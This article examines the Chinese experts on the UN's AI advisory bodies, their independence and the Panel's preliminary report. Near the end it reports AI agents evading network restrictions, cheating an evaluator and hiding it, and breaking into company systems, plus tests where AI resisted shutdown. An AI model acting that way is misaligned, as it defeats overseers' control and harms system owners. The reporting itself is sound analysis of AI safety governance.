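Four Chinese experts have served on the UN's two AI bodies: Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan on the Advisory Body, then Song Haitao and Wang Jian on the Panel. All four work at institutions funded by the Chinese state, which raises the question of how freely they can speak. The two pairs have very different public records.

### Posts and public statements

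Of the four, Zeng has the clearest record on the dangers of advanced AI. He is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation, and the founding director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to his Paris Peace Forum biography, *Zeng Yi*. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term.

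Zeng was advising his own government at the time. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list of positions on his laboratory's website, lists him on a science ministry committee on AI governance since 2019, and on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. A Chinese scientist with an official advisory post could therefore warn about extinction in public. However, his warning was about the technology and did not criticise Chinese policy, so it is little evidence of how freely he could criticise that policy.

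Zhang is a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. She led a group of academics who published a draft AI law for China in 2024. Her work is more about the legal duties of AI developers than about extinction. Neither she nor Zeng sits on the Panel.

Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which he set up in 2019 with support from the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. His work is mostly industrial. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026), his team has helped draft more than 100 technical standards, and the institute has helped start more than 20 technology companies. He co-leads a national working group on standards for humanoid robots and leads the Chinese side of a working group on computing and AI in BRICS, a bloc of large emerging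 economies.

His closest link to safety in that account is his centre's work on international standards, including safety requirements for humanoid robots. That work is only loosely related to whether people can keep control of advanced AI. In August 2025 he called bridging the global AI divide a pressing challenge, according to Zhang Yushuo's *Shanghai AI Institute Chief Song Haitao Sets Out China's Plan* (2025). Bridging that divide is also a priority of the Chinese government.

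The university praises Song for "advocating for Chinese perspectives" in international discussions of AI policy. The phrase comes from a congratulatory notice by his own university, and a scientist can sincerely hold a national perspective without anyone dictating it. His BRICS post is harder to reconcile with independence, because he acts for China in that role, which he must not do on the Panel.

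Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, and designed its system. Since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the Zhejiang provincial government set up with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. His biography on the UN member list includes nothing about the risks of AI. The Panel's joint publications are better evidence of either man's position on loss of control than these profiles are.

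It is unclear whether Beijing nominated them. Shanghai Jiao Tong University does not identify who proposed Song, and neither does *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (Yao, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University analysis that covers both men. Individuals could apply for themselves. The head of a city-funded institute who did so would very likely have told officials, but that would not make him their nominee.

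### Can experts from state-backed institutions be independent?

Panel members have the status of UN "experts on mission". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its preliminary report that each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Members must also follow UN regulations on experts' conduct and accountability, and declare their interests to the UN.

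The promise covers only instructions, so a member who guesses what a ministry or an employer would like and writes accordingly has not broken it. Outsiders cannot compare what members write with their declarations because the UN has not published them. Tucker and colleagues therefore proposed a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside. They also asked for published meeting summaries and for a clear separation between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate. They stressed that the gaps they had found were not evidence of capture.

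The UN could have applied a stricter test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended experts "with no direct ties to either industry or government". That would probably have ruled out Song and Wang. It would also have ruled out Qinghua Lu, who works for Australia's national science agency, and everyone employed by a technology company. The Panel would have lost several people who know first-hand how companies build AI and how governments use it. The proposal partly allowed for this by letting each working group include up to three experts with industry ties.

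The claim that experts from state-backed institutions cannot be independent fails as a general rule, since it would disqualify Lu too. A narrower and more persuasive claim is that independence depends on what the state can do to an expert who displeases it. A tenured professor at a public university in Minnesota can contradict Washington and keep the job, while the director of a Chinese laboratory whose post and budget depend on officials probably has more to lose. This is a reason to be cautious about what Song and Wang leave unsaid, but it does not make the findings they have signed less sound.

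### Company employees and AI funders

Members who work for companies face a similar problem. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind in Paris, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Oweke notes that some of the big American technology firms with staff on the Panel have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. Governments widely agreed during the negotiations that the Panel should be protected from these companies, but Oweke doubts that they have succeeded.

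In September 2026, Ahmed reported in Byline Times, a British news outlet, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. That allegation concerns private money, not governments. Tucker and colleagues had already criticised the Panel's funding in July. The preliminary report names four donors but does not give the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the support was in cash. Tucker and colleagues also found it awkward that three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth were paying for a panel that warns about concentrated power.

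Wang holds a state post and previously worked in business. In a passage on open-source AI, the Panel credits Chinese developers with giving the field "a powerful impetus" and names Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. It also names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, and GigaChat from Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank where Andrei Neznamov is a managing director. Four Panel members have past or present ties to companies whose products the passage names.

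These models are well known, and it would be hard to write a history of open AI without most of them, so the passage is not a sign of favouritism. But readers cannot find out whether Wang still has a financial interest in Alibaba, or whether any of the four stayed out of the drafting. For Wang, a possible conflict of interest may be a more practical concern than instructions from the Chinese government.

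### Nationality and workplace

China and the United States each have two nationals on the Panel. Two members have their main post at a Chinese institution and eleven at an American one. Six of the eleven work at American universities: Vipin Kumar, Martha Palmer, Adji Bousso Dieng, Aleksandra Korolova, Hoda Heidari and Alvitta Ottley. The other five are the four company employees and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan, chief AI officer at PATH, a health non-profit based in Seattle. Only Kumar and Palmer count as American under the nationality rule. Including secondary posts, such as co-chair Maria Ressa's professorship at Columbia University, would raise the American total.

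The two counts differ because American universities and companies recruit worldwide, while the UN's limit is based on citizenship. No foreign member of the Panel works at a Chinese institution. Nationality shows which countries have a citizen among the authors and which government may be able to pressure a member. Workplace is a better guide to who pays members and whose research they know well. It is still imperfect, since Tadesse and Barral work for American companies but live outside the United States.

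Yao and colleagues saw the list of candidates as a challenge to the traditional dominance of European and North American institutions. The members' nationalities fit that description, but about half of the members have their main post at a European or North American institution.

For China, both counts come to 5 per cent of the Panel, although it has as many seats as the rules allow. According to the preliminary report, Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, about a third of the total, while American institutions produced 59, more than half, and the rest of the world produced 13. American institutions employ more than a quarter of the Panel.

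### How the Panel wrote its preliminary report

The Panel says it produced the report in the three months after its first meeting in early March 2026. It published the report on 1 July. Its members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told reporters at the launch that they had written the report together in "about a month and a half", according to an automatic UN transcript. The members had help from three drafters at the United Nations University, who answered to the Panel on content, and from nine rapporteurs on the staff of five UN bodies.

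Ressa called the result "the minimum we all agree on". She said that 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings therefore need the most evidence and negotiation. The report's disclaimer is more guarded, describing a "broad consensus" and adding that no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer is the safer guide to what a signature means, because it would be unnecessary if all 40 had agreed on every sentence.

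Ressa also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". If she is right, the Chinese and American members did not form opposing camps. She saw the work firsthand, but as a co-chair she has an interest in presenting the Panel as united.

Tucker and colleagues thought the report played down disagreement, which the Panel's mandate is to document along with consensus. They wanted the Panel to set out competing scientific views and say how confident it was in each finding. That would also help answer questions about the Chinese members. The Panel has published no record of who objected to what, so outsiders cannot tell whether Song or Wang argued against a passage or lost an argument over one.

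### What the report says about matters close to China

The preliminary report estimates that the United States had 75 per cent and China 15 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. These shares do not cover all AI computing, but a reporter at the launch said the two countries controlled roughly 90 per cent of global AI computing power, and a note under one of the report's charts also applies the American figure to global capacity. The estimate would miss clusters that their owners keep secret, in China or elsewhere.

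The Panel found that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. It warned that such concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". It also wrote that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, and that states have growing reasons to use control of the media to influence the output of AI models. It supported the point about media with a study of 37 countries, in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably.

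These passages describe practices for which critics often blame China, but name no country. This omission does not by itself show that the Chinese members kept China's name out, because the Panel was just as discreet about a case in the United States. In 2024, someone used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in a primary, and the report refers to Biden only as "a sitting Head of State".

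Other passages suit Beijing rather well. The Panel says open-weight models, which anyone can download, have an advantage for national sovereignty because the producer cannot cut off access later. It also says suppliers have "coercive power" when they can withdraw computing support. It lists the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai among the places where useful dialogue already happens, and calls a UN platform for such dialogue a promising option.

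These points cannot be traced to Song or Wang, because any member from a country that depends on foreign AI might have wanted them included. The Panel also described the drawbacks of open-weight models, on which China's offer to developing countries relies. Users can remove the safeguards, and the producers cannot see or stop misuse.

The Panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It cited laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In September it devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to a real incident. Between May and July 2026, without a human directing the individual steps, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts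 of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel said that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the Panel had presented a company's poor security and oversight as a technical mystery. They would have put more weight on legal liability.

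The brief relied on disclosures by the two companies and an independent investigation by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The Panel could not have written a similar brief about an accident at a Chinese company unless somebody had disclosed it. Chinese members might in principle help with such disclosures, since the Panel points out that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

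Song and Wang are among the 40 people named as authors on the preliminary report, and no member refused to sign off on it. They have therefore accepted, at least in broad terms, a text that treats loss of control as a serious risk and criticises mass surveillance. That makes the findings harder for anyone in China to dismiss as purely Western worries. The author list does not show how much either man wrote, whether he softened anything, or whether Chinese officials privately approved the text or strongly disliked it. The report also does not commit Beijing, since its disclaimer says it should not be read as the view of any government.

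### Zeng and the International AI Safety Report

Governments have a more open role in the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment of advanced AI that Yoshua Bengio also chairs. Zeng appears as China's nominee on a British government list of the report's advisers, updated on 4 July 2025. The advisory panel has places for nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The nominees advise Bengio on the content and are supposed to promote the findings at home. Some countries chose officials, including the United States, which nominated a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. China, like Brazil and India, chose an academic. India's nominee, Balaraman Ravindran, now also sits on the UN Panel.

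Zeng had a known mandate from his government, but he was an adviser rather than an author. No such mandate is known for Song and Wang, who are authors. Comments from Zeng as China's nominee would therefore be better evidence of Beijing's views on advanced AI than Song's and Wang's signatures, though a nominee is not a government spokesman.

The British list predates the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so it does not show who, if anyone, advised on the final text for China. The UN Panel drew on that edition several times, including for its point that governments must act before the evidence is complete. It also cited an AI governance index by Zeng and colleagues when it argued that many governance measures have no way to check whether they work.
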